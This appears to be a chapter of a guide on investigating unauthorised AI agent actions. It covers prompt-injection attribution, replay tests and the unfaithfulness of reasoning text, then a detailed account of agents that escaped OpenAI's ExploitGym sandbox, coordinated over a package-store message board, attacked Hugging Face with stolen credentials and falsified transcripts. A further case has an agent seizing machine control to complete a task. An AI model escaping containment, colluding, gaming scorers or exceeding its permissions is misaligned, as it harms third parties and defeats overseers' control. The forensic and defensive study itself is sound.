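**These checks can miss harm that fits the request's wording.** In one ToolFence test, an injected line influenced which restaurant the agent chose from a list. All the calls passed because every name on the list was a permitted value. Similarly, AuthGraph would accept a false flight code if the attacker had tampered with the flight search itself, because the code would come from the right tool.

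These methods also work mainly from the user's request, so they help more with the mandate test than with the others. For example, the input to AuthGraph's planner would not include the company's rule that the finance manager must approve payments above £5,000. A company could add its policies to that input, but it would then have to retest the method.

When a request is vague, such as "tidy up this folder", the planner has to guess whether it permits deleting files. The checker then compares every later call with that guess, so it will flag every deletion if the planner guessed wrongly that none were allowed, and miss every unauthorised one if it guessed wrongly that they were. An investigator can run the planner several times and mark a call "cannot be determined" when the plans differ on whether it was allowed.

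**Errors by the judge.** AuthGraph depends heavily on its judge, the model that decides whether an unplanned call is suspicious. When Wang and colleagues removed that check, the share of attacks that succeeded against GPT-4o rose from 1% to 21%. The judge's instructions tell it to allow unplanned read-only calls when in doubt, if they are in the same area as the task. It might therefore miss an agent that reads every customer's record to answer a question about one of them.

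In the earlier version of the ToolFence paper, Li and colleagues had a model judge every call. About 4.4% of attacks succeeded, compared with 0.2% for the full system, which used fixed rules first. The judge can also read the attacker's text in the evidence, which may mislead it as easily as it misled the agent.

### How many flags will be wrong

Even an accurate checker can produce mostly false flags when unauthorised calls are rare. Suppose a log contains 10,000 calls, of which 10 were unauthorised. A checker detects 90% of unauthorised calls and wrongly flags 1% of legitimate ones:

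| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unauthorised | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Legitimate | about 100 | about 9,890 | 9,990 |
| Total | about 109 | about 9,891 | 10,000 |

Only about one flag in twelve is right. In general, if p is the share of calls that were unauthorised, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of flags that are right is

`d × p / (d × p + f × (1 − p))`

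The false-alarm rate matters most here. Raising detection from 90% to 100% would add one true flag, while cutting false alarms from 1% to 0.1% would remove about 90 false flags, leaving nearly half of the flags correct. A checker can look better than this on benchmarks, because they contain a far higher proportion of attacks than an ordinary company's logs do.

A flag is therefore a reason to review a call, but by itself it is weak evidence against the agent. Flagging still saves a lot of time. Reviewing 109 flagged calls at ten minutes each takes about 18 hours, while spending one minute on every call would take 167 hours. False flags also tend to come in groups, because the checker may flag a whole session after misreading one request. A reviewer can often dismiss these flags together.

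The unauthorised call that the checker missed is harder to find. A random sample of 200 unflagged calls would have about a 2% chance of including it. It is better to choose calls for review by their consequences, and to have a person check every large payment, permanent deletion and change of permissions, whether or not the checker flagged it.

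## Finding what led to an unauthorised action

Several explanations can fit the same unauthorised action. In the earlier example, a sub-agent sent message `m-82` to an outside address while summarising a supplier's thread. A line in the thread may have led it to do so, the main agent may have worded its task badly, or a faulty tool may have filled in the wrong address. The company needs to know which, because it would respond differently to an attacker, a dishonest employee and a software bug.

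Five explanations cover most incidents:

| Explanation | Records that support it | Records that count against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An intruder used the agent's credentials without the agent | Log entries under the agent's identity with no matching tool call; an unfamiliar network address or calling software | A tool call whose result contains the identifier that the receiving system issued for the action |
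| A user steered the agent to data the user could not reach | The user's messages; permissions that let the agent's account open the data but not the user's | A complete session with no such request; proof that the user's own account had access |
| Prompt injection | A document, tool result or tool description that calls for the action, which the agent read beforehand | A full copy of the model's input with no such text; an action that came before the reading; re-runs in which removing the text makes no difference |
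| The model exceeded its mandate unprompted | A full copy of the model's input in which nothing calls for the action; re-runs that repeat the action without any suspect text | An instruction from a user, a document or another agent; a harness that cut out a limit the user had set |
| A configuration or tool fault | A difference between the call the model returned and the call that ran; code that doesn't match the tool's description; a wrong value supplied by the application | The same arguments at every stage, and tool code that did what its description promised |

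An unprompted error by the model is the hardest of these to establish, because the investigator has to show that no instruction existed, which requires the full input the model received. If only part of the transcript survives, the investigator can report finding no injected text in it, but not that the model acted unprompted.

The explanations can also combine, for example when an injected instruction succeeds only because a role has too many permissions.

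### Stolen credentials

An AWS guide to investigating with CloudTrail gives an example of stolen credentials. An intruder exploits a flaw in a web application to obtain temporary credentials for its server's role, `webdev`. The log shows that role trying to create a user called `adm1n` from command-line software on Windows, signing in through a web browser, and calling an AI model in another Region. A web server has little reason to do any of this. AWS also asks why the role had access to the AI service, which the company had no business need for. A configuration fault therefore contributed to the incident.

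These entries lack the `invokedBy` field, which CloudTrail fills in when an AWS service makes a request on someone's behalf. AWS takes the field's absence as confirmation that the requests didn't come from a legitimate service, but this doesn't hold for a harness that calls AWS directly, because its ordinary entries would lack the field too. Comparing the suspicious entries with some from a normal day is safer. *Agentic AI in the enterprise*, a guide for incident responders, recommends preserving at least one known-good session from the same agent for comparison.

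For `m-82`, the sub-agent's transcript contains both the call and the identifier that the mail server issued. Unless someone falsified the transcript, this rules out an intruder who used the mail account without going through the agent.

### The insider case reported by Unit 42

The *Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026), by the security company Palo Alto Networks, briefly describes an insider who used their company's AI assistant to prepare an attack. Forensic analysis showed that the insider had used it to research internal systems, write a custom denial-of-service script (one that overloads a system until it stops responding) and fix errors as they arose. Palo Alto Networks' incident response team, Unit 42, thinks the assistant made up for skills the insider lacked.

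The description doesn't say whether the assistant or the insider ran the script. This matters when investigating the agent's own actions, because an assistant that only wrote the script changed nothing itself. Entries under the assistant's identity in the attacked system's log would suggest that the assistant ran the script, while entries under the insider's account would suggest that the insider copied it and ran it elsewhere.

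The description also doesn't mention the assistant opening data that the insider couldn't reach. *Agentic AI in the enterprise* describes an employee steering an assistant to records beyond the employee's own permissions, and dates Unit 42's work on the case to April 2026. But the cases in Unit 42's report ran from October 2024 to September 2025, according to KBI.Media's *Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 Releases Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026). The guide may describe a different case, or it may have the details wrong. Either way, it isn't a sound basis for saying that the assistant in Unit 42's published case opened restricted records.

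This kind of misuse is easiest to prove from the user's messages, provided the investigator can show that the employee, rather than someone else using the account, wrote them.

### Who started the action

Gruber and Hilgert classify an agent's actions by how closely they follow from the user's instructions. If an employee writes "delete thread 55" and the assistant deletes it, the action was directly instructed. If she writes "tidy up my inbox" and it deletes the same thread, the assistant derived the action from an ambiguous instruction. If she asks only for a summary and it deletes the thread, the assistant initiated the action itself. Their fourth category is "indeterminate".

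The classification does not establish whether the action was authorised. Unit 42's insider gave the assistant direct instructions that the company would never have approved. An agent can also take a small step on its own initiative, such as looking up an account number, and stay well within its mandate.

Investigators can easily mistake a scheduled job for something the agent did on its own initiative. A deletion at 2 a.m. may have no recent user message before it because the user asked for a nightly clean-up a month earlier. With sub-agents, investigators can mistake an agent's instruction for a user's request, because OpenClaw records sub-agents' tasks under the role "user".

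Prompt injection doesn't fit the scale well. If a line in the supplier's thread led the sub-agent to send `m-82`, the action would count as self-initiated because the user didn't instruct it, even though the agent was following an instruction from someone with no right to give one. It is clearer to report the user's instruction and the suspected source of the action as two separate findings.

"Indeterminate" is a proper finding when the record of the user's request has expired or when the surviving records fit two explanations equally well. The report should identify the missing record and the question it would settle. For example, "The record of the task given to the sub-agent is missing, so we cannot determine whether the main agent asked it to send the message." Presenting the likelier explanation as established would be worse, especially if someone might lose their job over it.

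### Reasoning text as evidence of a cause

Suppose the sub-agent's transcript contains this reasoning: "The thread asks for a copy to go to this address, so I'll send one." This appears to show that the sub-agent sent the copy because the thread asked for it, and it is worth following up. But if the model's provider released only a summary of the reasoning, the part that mattered may be missing.

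Even complete reasoning text may not reflect what drove the agent's choice. *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs* (2026) cites Lanham and colleagues' finding that such text often doesn't reflect the actual decision process. In experiments by Turpin and colleagues, biased prompts led models to give plausible explanations that didn't match how they had reached their answers. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) concludes from this that audits based on unfaithful reasoning text are unsound, and warns that an attacker could exploit the mismatch to hide the real influence behind a coherent explanation.

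*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes faithful reasoning text, which reflects the information the model relied on, from valid reasoning text, whose steps are correct. An investigator mostly needs the text to be faithful. A stranger's email, for example, is a bad reason to act, but if the model relied on it, it explains the action. The paper recommends that anyone using reasoning text as evidence test whether it is representative rather than assume it is.

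People often skip that test. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), which examines cases where models reach correct answers through invalid reasoning, notes that people tend to analyse agents' thinking after the fact to understand what happened. It gives METR's investigation of the July 2026 incident as an example.

Reasoning text is still useful evidence. If it quotes a line from the supplier's thread, that is good evidence that the line reached the model. If the agent gives one reason there before acting and a different one afterwards, at least one is incomplete or wrong. If the reasoning text doesn't mention an injected line, that is much weaker evidence that the line had no effect, because a model can be influenced by a line without mentioning it. The investigator therefore can't rule out injection on that basis.

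### Matching values

If an address in a tool call matches one in a document the agent had read, the agent may have copied it from there. The match is stronger evidence when the address appears in fewer of the places the agent looked. If the outside address in `m-82` appears in the supplier's thread and nowhere else the agent looked, the agent almost certainly got it there, but if it also appears in the contact list, either could be the source.

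A match on the address still doesn't show why the agent sent the message. The address might appear in an ordinary signature in the thread, and the main agent might have told the sub-agent to copy in everyone on the thread. Yun and colleagues also distinguish a matching value from what influenced the model.

A missing match doesn't rule out influence either. A document that urges the reader to act quickly might lead an agent to skip an approval, even if no value in the call came from that document.

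How relevant a document looks is a poor guide to its effect. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) tested agents that search in several steps by deleting one of ten search results at a single step, keeping everything before that step the same, and letting the agent continue. How useful a document seemed on its own did not predict how much deleting it changed the search.

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) recommends recording each call, its result, and whatever later used that result. The investigator can then narrow the search to a list of everything that might have influenced the unauthorised call, and choose what to test.

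### Re-running the session without the suspect text

The most direct way to test whether a piece of text influenced the agent is to run the agent again without it. For `m-82`, the investigator restores the sub-agent's input as it was when the sub-agent first read the supplier's thread. One set of runs uses the original thread, and the other replaces the suspect line with a harmless sentence of similar length, because a shorter email might itself change the output. Both sets use the original model version, settings and tool descriptions, and a stand-in for the mail server records each email without sending it.

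Model output varies, so one run of each kind would prove very little. Here are four possible results with 20 runs per condition:

| Runs that sent the email, with the line | Runs that sent it, without the line | Chance of so large a gap if the line had no effect | Interpretation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 13 of 20 | 1 of 20 | About 1 in 15,000 | Strong evidence that the line influenced the agent |
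| 4 of 20 | 1 of 20 | About 1 in 6 | Inconclusive; more runs needed |
| 13 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 1 in 2 | The agent usually sends the email anyway |
| 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | Not applicable | The runs didn't reproduce the action |

The chances come from Fisher's exact test, which holds the total number of emails fixed and calculates how often a random split between the two conditions would favour the original thread at least as strongly as the observed split did.

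With 13 against 1, removing the line lowered the rate from 65% to 5%. The true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 31 to 77 percentage points. If p₁ is the rate with the line and p₀ the rate without it, the probability that an email sent with the line present would not have gone out without it is at least

`(p₁ − p₀) / p₁`

Here that is (65 − 5) / 65, or about 92%. This is the closest the test comes to describing the original incident. It assumes that the re-runs match the original conditions, and each rate is estimated from only 20 runs.

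A result of 13 against 12 suggests that the line wasn't needed, although 20 runs are too few to rule out a moderate effect. The investigator should then look at the task that the main agent wrote. Another email in the thread may also contain the same line. Removing only one copy may then change nothing because the other still works, so the investigator has to remove all copies together.

If the action never recurs in the re-runs, the test can't show whether removing an input prevents it. An agent that takes an action in one run out of 20 on average has about a 36% chance of not taking it in any of 20 re-runs. Yun and colleagues had this problem when they tried removing suspect inputs from their simulated banking runs. Only one case was eligible, and the incident did not recur in two runs with the original input or in two runs with the input removed. They correctly reported that they could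 not identify the effect of removing it. Even an action that the agent takes half the time has a 25% chance of not occurring in either of two runs.

### Why the runs differ

Gruber and Hilgert identify three sources of variation in OpenClaw. The model chooses its words partly at random, the harness may assemble slightly different context each time, and outside services may return different answers. An investigator can control the last two by replaying a saved input and saved tool results. The model's output may still vary, even on its most predictable setting. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) cites work showing that this output can change with the load on the provider's servers, because the servers process requests in batches and the batch can affect the calculation.

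The test's result also depends on where the investigator restarts the run. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) describes a method that takes little compute: it keeps earlier steps fixed, changes only the model's input at one decision, and samples the next action several times. This works well if the sub-agent called `send_email` immediately after reading the thread. But if it first wrote itself a note saying "send a copy to this address", the note would remain in the input after the investigator removed the line, and the test could wrongly indicate that the line didn't lead to the call.

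Restarting earlier avoids that mistake but can cause another. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) points out that redrawing one step also redraws every random step after it, so the outcome may change for reasons unrelated to the investigator's edit. *ReplayRCA* (2026) controls for this with a placebo, in which the agent's original action goes through the same restore-and-continue process as the replacement. The investigator's unchanged runs serve the same purpose if they restart from the same point, but the original transcript alone is not enough for comparison.

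The copy may also behave differently from the original system. *ReplayRCA* re-executes every recorded action before changing anything and checks that each result matches the record byte for byte. This is feasible in a simulated environment that always responds the same way, but much harder with a live mailbox. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) criticises earlier replay studies for not reporting how closely their re-runs match the original, and notes that *Causal Agent Replay* was validated only on two synthetic models. An investigator should report how many of the unchanged runs made the same calls as the original session before reaching the disputed action. If few of them did, the result mostly reflects how the copy behaves and is weak evidence about the incident.

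A re-run may also be impossible because the provider has retired the model or nobody logged the full input. Investigators then have to base their finding on the other records, and it is more likely to be "indeterminate".

### An audit of 450 decisions

Research on other agents can show whether an explanation is plausible. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested how different sources of information affect an agent's next action. The researchers wrote 250 tasks and adapted another 200 from two existing benchmarks. Each task combined eight pieces of context, such as the user's current request, a trusted directory entry, an outdated memory and a note from an untrusted source. The researchers checked the choice of tool and two argument values separately, because a source may be entitled to determine one but not another.

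In the main test, the researchers added a sentence to the prompt and labelled its source as either trusted or untrusted, keeping everything else the same. Some sentences supported the correct choice, while others proposed a competing one, such as cancelling an order instead of exchanging an item. Across five open-weight models, changing the label changed the chosen tool or value in 5.4% of the competing cases and 1.7% of the supporting ones.

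A change can be a correction. When the label on a competing sentence changed from trusted to untrusted, 4.0% of choices went from wrong to right, while 1.2% became wrong. The models therefore gave untrusted sentences less weight, as they should, but they didn't ignore them, since the error rate was 6.7% with no added sentence and 9.5% with a competing sentence labelled untrusted. The effect varied by model, and the smallest model made slightly fewer errors with the untrusted sentence than without it.

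These prompts included an explicit rule about which sources could determine the action. Without that rule, untrusted competing sentences led to errors in 14.9% of cases. The rule reduced one Mistral model's error rate from 20.8% to 2.7% but did not help the DeepSeek model.

Liao and colleagues also tested the model with the full context, with one piece of authorised evidence removed, and with all the unauthorised competing material removed as well. In 2.4% of 12,120 comparisons, the model was right with the full context, wrong when only the authorised evidence was missing, and right again when the competing material was also missing. In one task, the user had authorised two bags on a flight, but an outdated preference was for four. The model chose two with the full context, four without the user's authorisation, and two again when the outdated preference was also removed.

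This is a reason to treat untrusted or outdated text as a possible cause even if the prompt labelled it correctly, and to look for information that was missing. For example, if the assistant emailed an old address, a directory lookup may have failed that morning, leaving only the outdated address in its memory. A correct action doesn't show that the agent ignored the untrusted material, because the good evidence may have outweighed it.

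None of these percentages is the probability that a particular line caused a particular action. The researchers built tasks that mixed authorised and unauthorised material, so the rates don't show how often agents go wrong in ordinary use. The main tests covered a few open-weight models and asked each for a single next action. They put the source label in the prompt text, whereas a real agent might receive the material through an email tool. The labels depended partly on judgement, and the consensus of outside reviewers matched the researchers' labels only 78.9% of the time.

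The test with missing evidence can't isolate a cause even within the study, because the researchers removed all the competing material at once. Liao and colleagues say the pattern doesn't prove that any one piece caused the error. For `m-82`, the investigator could not tell from a 2.4% rate among other models on other tasks whether the supplier's line mattered. Twenty re-runs of the sub-agent with the line and twenty without it would be much better evidence.

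## The OpenAI and Hugging Face investigation and other cases

In July 2026, investigators had to find out what had led hundreds of AI agents to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in turning software flaws into working attacks, when some of the agents got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems.

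Three groups reconstructed the events. Hugging Face studied the intruder's actions, and OpenAI studied its internal records. Two staff members from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, studied the agents' transcripts and their messages to one another.

### From the first alert to attribution

The agents got out through Artifactory, a package store that OpenAI ran so that agents could install software without internet access. They also used it as a message board. OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives this sequence:

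| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool reported scanning inside OpenAI's research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that they didn't need to stop the run. |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that someone had gained administrator access to Artifactory. OpenAI took it offline, preserved its storage and rebuilt it. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. |
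| 11 to 13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems and moved through them. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion. |
| 19 July | A new alert led OpenAI to another ExploitGym run, and responders began shutting the evaluation down. |
| 20 July | OpenAI linked its agents to the intrusion. |

By 27 June, responders had found that agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. Another internal team had noticed message-board activity a month earlier. But when OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory, the leaders in charge of incident response were still unaware of the board or of how much it mattered. An investigator should therefore find out who knew about a warning sign and when, because some people in a company may know about it while those able to stop the agents do not.

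The alert of 19 July came from agents' activity inside OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI says this activity did not contribute to the Hugging Face intrusion. While investigating the alert, responders found an outside storage account where agents had been keeping files, including some Hugging Face credentials. OpenAI told Hugging Face, which replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials during its own response. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) calls this his favourite detail, because OpenAI discovered that it was responsible by asking for credentials to be revoked.

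The matching credentials alone would have been weak evidence, because agents had found some of their credentials on public websites, where an unrelated intruder could have found them too. But Hugging Face's investigation also found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same outside storage account. An unrelated intruder would have been unlikely to match on all three.

The two companies could have made the connection sooner. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected.

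### What each set of records could show

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets. The company could tell that the intruder was an autonomous system working from many short-lived sandboxes, but it didn't know which model the system used.

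Hugging Face later published a technical timeline covering about 17,600 actions. According to a passage quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), Hugging Face reconstructed them from logs on a code sandbox that the intruder had used, rather than from its own servers' logs. The count also includes actions from before the break-in. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, by noze, lists 3,779 actions for 9 July and 1,135 for 10 July, so more than a quarter came before agents first extracted data from a production server on 11 July.

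OpenAI used its records to trace the agents back to where they started, and could see how they had left the test environment and which two models had taken part. Most of the activity came from an internal research model, and the rest came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released to the public. OpenAI could also search records from earlier months, and found that the first post on a message board was made on 12 May.

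OpenAI also reports that agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. It says the count grew as the agents' programs on those servers reported back, so the count might have missed any server where a program ran but never reported. Hugging Face's own records are therefore better evidence of the full damage.

METR and Redwood Research had the best evidence of how the agents worked together. They could match a message on the board to the agent that wrote it, see which agents read it, and follow what those agents did next.

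| | Hugging Face | OpenAI | METR and Redwood Research |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main evidence | About 17,600 intruder actions and its own security data | Alerts, server and network records, transcripts | About 1,300 transcripts, over 70,000 messages and files |
| Best placed to show | Which of its data and credentials the intruder reached | How the agents got out, and what happened before July | Who told whom what, and the reasons agents gave |
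| Hard to show alone | Whose agents they were | The full damage at Hugging Face | Whether OpenAI's safeguards and response were adequate |

The headline numbers need interpretation. METR's figure of roughly 700 attacking agents includes any that did something clearly useful to the attack, such as searching the web for exposed Hugging Face credentials, not only those that entered Hugging Face's systems. The agents wrote about 1.2 million relevant entries, but more than a million of these were pieces of fewer than 6,000 files, each split into hundreds or thousands of entries.

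### Where the accounts agree and differ

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. METR's team looked for moments when an agent had seen the real time, for example by running a command that prints the date, and assumed that the steps between those moments were evenly spaced in time. If an agent saw 10:00 and then, sixty steps later, 11:00, the team would estimate that the thirtieth step happened at 10:30. The estimate would be wrong if one slow step took up most of the hour, so the team tested the method against 20 exact times that OpenAI had retrieved.

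The results are close to OpenAI's own timeline for three of these four events:

| Event | OpenAI | METR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An agent shared working Hugging Face credentials | 10 July, 09:41 | About 09:40 |
| A Hugging Face server disclosed internal data | 11 July, 04:38 | About 04:40 |
| An agent ran a command on a Hugging Face server | 11 July, 16:07 | About 16:00 |
| First message on the main board | 8 July, 16:01 | 8 July, about 23:00 |

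This agreement is less independent than it looks, because OpenAI supplied the transcripts and METR took some technical details from the companies' timelines. The end of the intrusion provides better confirmation. Hugging Face reported cutting off access on 13 July, and the transcripts show agents finding that day that their credentials no longer worked.

The seven-hour gap in the last row probably arose because the two groups timed different events. Agents posted messages by creating directories with the text as their names. OpenAI's entry records the successful creation of a directory, but only the transcript shows what each directory was for. In METR's account, the agent that founded the board first created some directories as a test, and about seven hours later asked other agents for help.

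The accounts also differ on how many credentials the agent found on 10 July. OpenAI counts 14 and METR counts two. Checking the message in which the agent shared them should settle this.

The largest disagreement is about motive. Hugging Face inferred that the intruder was trying to steal the test's solutions, and OpenAI also describes the attack as an attempt to find answers. METR, however, concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how ExploitGym's automatic scorer worked.

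METR's explanation fits the transcripts better. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to generate the secret codes that count as correct answers. They didn't simply submit these codes, because they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any code they had obtained improperly. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had no such check, but agents who believed in one would have had little use for more stolen answers and good reason to study the scorer.

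METR's numbers are less decisive. Its AI readers examined 100 agents that joined during the peak hour and found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 were looking for solutions or other agents' transcripts. They judged the scorer to be the main motive for about 60 agents, and solutions or transcripts for about 30. METR's staff did not have time to check these labels carefully, and they say the two motives were often hard to separate.

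### Shared credentials

OpenAI designed many of its test runs to share one Artifactory credential, so the credential alone couldn't show which agent had made a request. OpenAI stopped giving new runs the shared credential when it rebuilt Artifactory, but agents then found ways to use the service anonymously, and anonymous requests are no easier to trace to a particular agent.

The problem continued at Hugging Face, where agents used real users' credentials and shared them on the board. A log entry could therefore name a user who had nothing to do with the attack, and dozens of agents might have acted under the same name. OpenAI doesn't report how much time the shared credentials added to its investigation.

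The names on the board were also unreliable. Agents used handles such as `PHASEONE10841`, but any agent could post under any name, and one admitted to accidentally impersonating another. On 13 July some agents began signing messages cryptographically, but by the end of that day only 429 of the more than 63,000 messages on the board had cryptographic signatures.

METR's team instead searched the transcripts for the tool call that wrote each message. This works without a credential or an honest signature, but only if the investigator has the transcript of the agent that wrote the message.

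### Six days on site

The METR team worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. On the first visit, OpenAI provided about 80 transcripts and then 200 more, which its staff had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion.

On the second visit, the team tested whether this selection was complete. They took 100 random messages from the board. Fifteen concerned the Hugging Face attack, and the team could trace only three of these to their author. OpenAI searched more carefully and traced six. It then repeated the test with about 300 messages on the attack and traced a quarter of them, so the investigators had been studying a minority of the relevant activity.

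OpenAI then supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for the board's address. The team repeated the test and identified the likely author of 99 out of 100 messages. METR concludes that the agents in its transcripts were responsible for "well over 95%" of the board's activity. That is a fair best estimate, but a true share of about 95% could also produce one miss in 100.

The test starts from the board, so it would not reveal if the transcripts were missing an agent that attacked Hugging Face without posting a message.

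The larger set changed the findings. The team didn't discover until the third visit that agents had falsified parts of their transcripts, because an earlier search for deception had missed it. Investigators could use the same test whenever a company chooses the records they see. They need a second record that the company didn't filter, such as a mail server's log, so they can check how many of its entries appear in the records the company supplied.

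Some evidence was missing even from the larger set:

- Resets of the agents' test machines had erased an estimated 3% to 4% of their activity after they found the board. One agent noticed messages on the board that it had written but had no memory of.
- Some transcripts ended too early. In one case, a program that an agent had started was still posting three and a half hours after the agent's transcript stopped.
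- OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, a day after agents had gained control of the machines it ran on. METR saw agents try to delete messages and fail, but had no transcripts from that last day.
- OpenAI's rebuild on 6 July had wiped an earlier board, and METR saw only one transcript from before then.

The team also couldn't re-run the main model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, so they couldn't test, for example, whether an agent would have attacked Hugging Face without reading the board. Their conclusions about causes therefore depend on what agents wrote and on patterns across many runs.

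### Relying on AI readers

Most of the transcripts were very long, and many ran to millions of tokens, far more than three people could read in six days. So the team had GPT-5.6 Sol search the transcripts, classify behaviour and write over a thousand pages of results. They estimate that this used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free.

METR describes these AI readers as "often-unreliable". One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two datasets. A third described an agent that had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-looking title, but didn't make clear that this was deceptive. The team found that the readers often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about.

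GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that took part in the attack. METR did not catch the model lying about the transcripts, but isn't confident it would have noticed. Investigators in this position could give a sample of the transcripts to another company's model. They could also add a few passages with known answers, to measure how much the models miss.

Hugging Face first tried commercial models as AI readers, but the providers' safety filters blocked requests that contained real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. Hugging Face reports that the analysis took hours instead of days. METR's team ran into similar filters until OpenAI switched them off. A company that plans to use an AI reader should test it on realistic attack logs before an incident.

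### Redactions and questions out of scope

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report. METR's private version contained more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed 30, so the published report paraphrases many of the others. METR marks these paraphrases, but outside readers can't check them against the originals. METR says that OpenAI made no other redactions that mattered to the conclusions, except where the report notes them.

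Investigators who depend on a company's invitation may treat it gently. METR took no payment but accepted the free credits. It acknowledges that it considered whether a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected its judgement during drafting and redaction. METR still stands by its conclusions. The record of the visits offers some support, since the team told OpenAI that its first selection was inadequate and received a much better one.

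The scope is a more serious limit. OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions, mostly about the agents' behaviour and reasoning. The team did not examine OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, or the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes, as Redwood Research also notes. Nor did the team examine how training had produced the behaviour or whether the agents had attacked anyone else.

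The scope therefore excluded the 27 June decision to let the run continue. Outsiders mainly have OpenAI's account of that decision, in which the company concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. OpenAI also says that its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. METR didn't check this claim and didn't see OpenAI's report before publication.

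### Did the agents know the attack was outside their task?

METR reports that agents recognised the attack as outside their task and joined it anyway. There is also good evidence, independent of what the agents believed, that the attack was outside the task. In ExploitGym, each agent was instructed to use one particular flaw in one particular target, whereas the prompts in Anthropic's evaluation breaches set no limits on where to look. Hugging Face also had not consented to an attack.

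The reasoning text of some agents is also direct evidence that they recognised this limit, although, as the previous section explained, such text may not reveal why a model acted. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another described the attack as malicious and decided not to take part.

It is much less clear how many agents acknowledged that the behaviour was unintended. METR's staff had AI readers check only 10 to 30 transcripts for this, from the early set that OpenAI had selected. The readers often found such acknowledgements, but METR doesn't give a count. METR lists 12 searches of the full set, and none of them covered this question.

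METR also found no agent that had concluded that hacking Hugging Face was part of its task. But finding none in 30 random transcripts is consistent with a true rate of up to about 10%, and finding none in 10 is consistent with a rate of up to about 26%. The evidence supports the claim that many agents recognised the limit, but the sample is too small to extend that claim to the agents in general, as METR's summary does.

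The readers' bias probably doesn't explain the finding. METR worried that the readers were too charitable to the agents, which would make them more likely to overlook an admission than to invent one.

Some agents may also have believed they were following orders. Of the 100 agents that METR's readers examined, 25 joined at least partly because another agent had assigned them work or they were dividing it up. OpenAI trains its models to cooperate through an official tool, and thinks the models may have carried this habit over to improvised channels. But the agents posting on the board had no authority to order an attack, so an assignment that another agent followed was a form of prompt injection.

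A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried to.

### Impossible tasks

The tasks help explain why the agents started looking for other routes. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had solved in OpenAI's tests. These 198 made up 22% of all the tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one of the other 700.

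This doesn't prove that impossible tasks caused the attack. Agents probably work longer on tasks they can't solve, and OpenAI found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to use the board. To separate the effect of impossible tasks from the effect of longer reasoning, investigators would need to compare solvable and unsolvable tasks with the same time limit.

After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often agents try to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate fell more than 100-fold when OpenAI used the harness and instructions from its commercial products. The research runs had used lighter instructions and fewer safeguards, so an investigator should list the configuration as a contributing cause alongside the model's behaviour.

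### Other cases at OpenAI

OpenAI's review of earlier training runs found a smaller case with a similar cause. An agent had to publish a post on a local test website with a particular "updated" time, but the site offered no way to set it. The agent discovered that its browser had full control of the machine, gave itself the same control, and changed the time directly. The training system rewarded it for completing the task.

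The rule that an agent may take steps necessary to its task makes sense only for steps that the person giving the instruction would have expected or accepted. Otherwise, when a task is impossible by permitted means, the rule would allow any workaround that succeeds. In this case, taking over the machine may well have been necessary, because the permitted tools could not produce the result. The agent should still have reported that it couldn't set the time.

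On 26 May, agents in an unrelated OpenAI project found six exposed Hugging Face credentials and used them to create a repository on the site. OpenAI says it has no evidence that this was connected to the July attack, although both involved OpenAI's agents, Hugging Face and exposed credentials. These similarities are good reasons to look for a connection, but investigators need a specific link, such as a reused credential or a message between the two groups of agents, before treating the May incident as the first stage of the attack.

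OpenAI did find a link of that kind on 19 July. A different internal model came across material that the earlier agents had left in Artifactory, including an encrypted signing key and the means to decrypt it. Its agents used these to make themselves administrators again. An investigator who looked only at the second group's prompts and permissions would not have found where that access came from.
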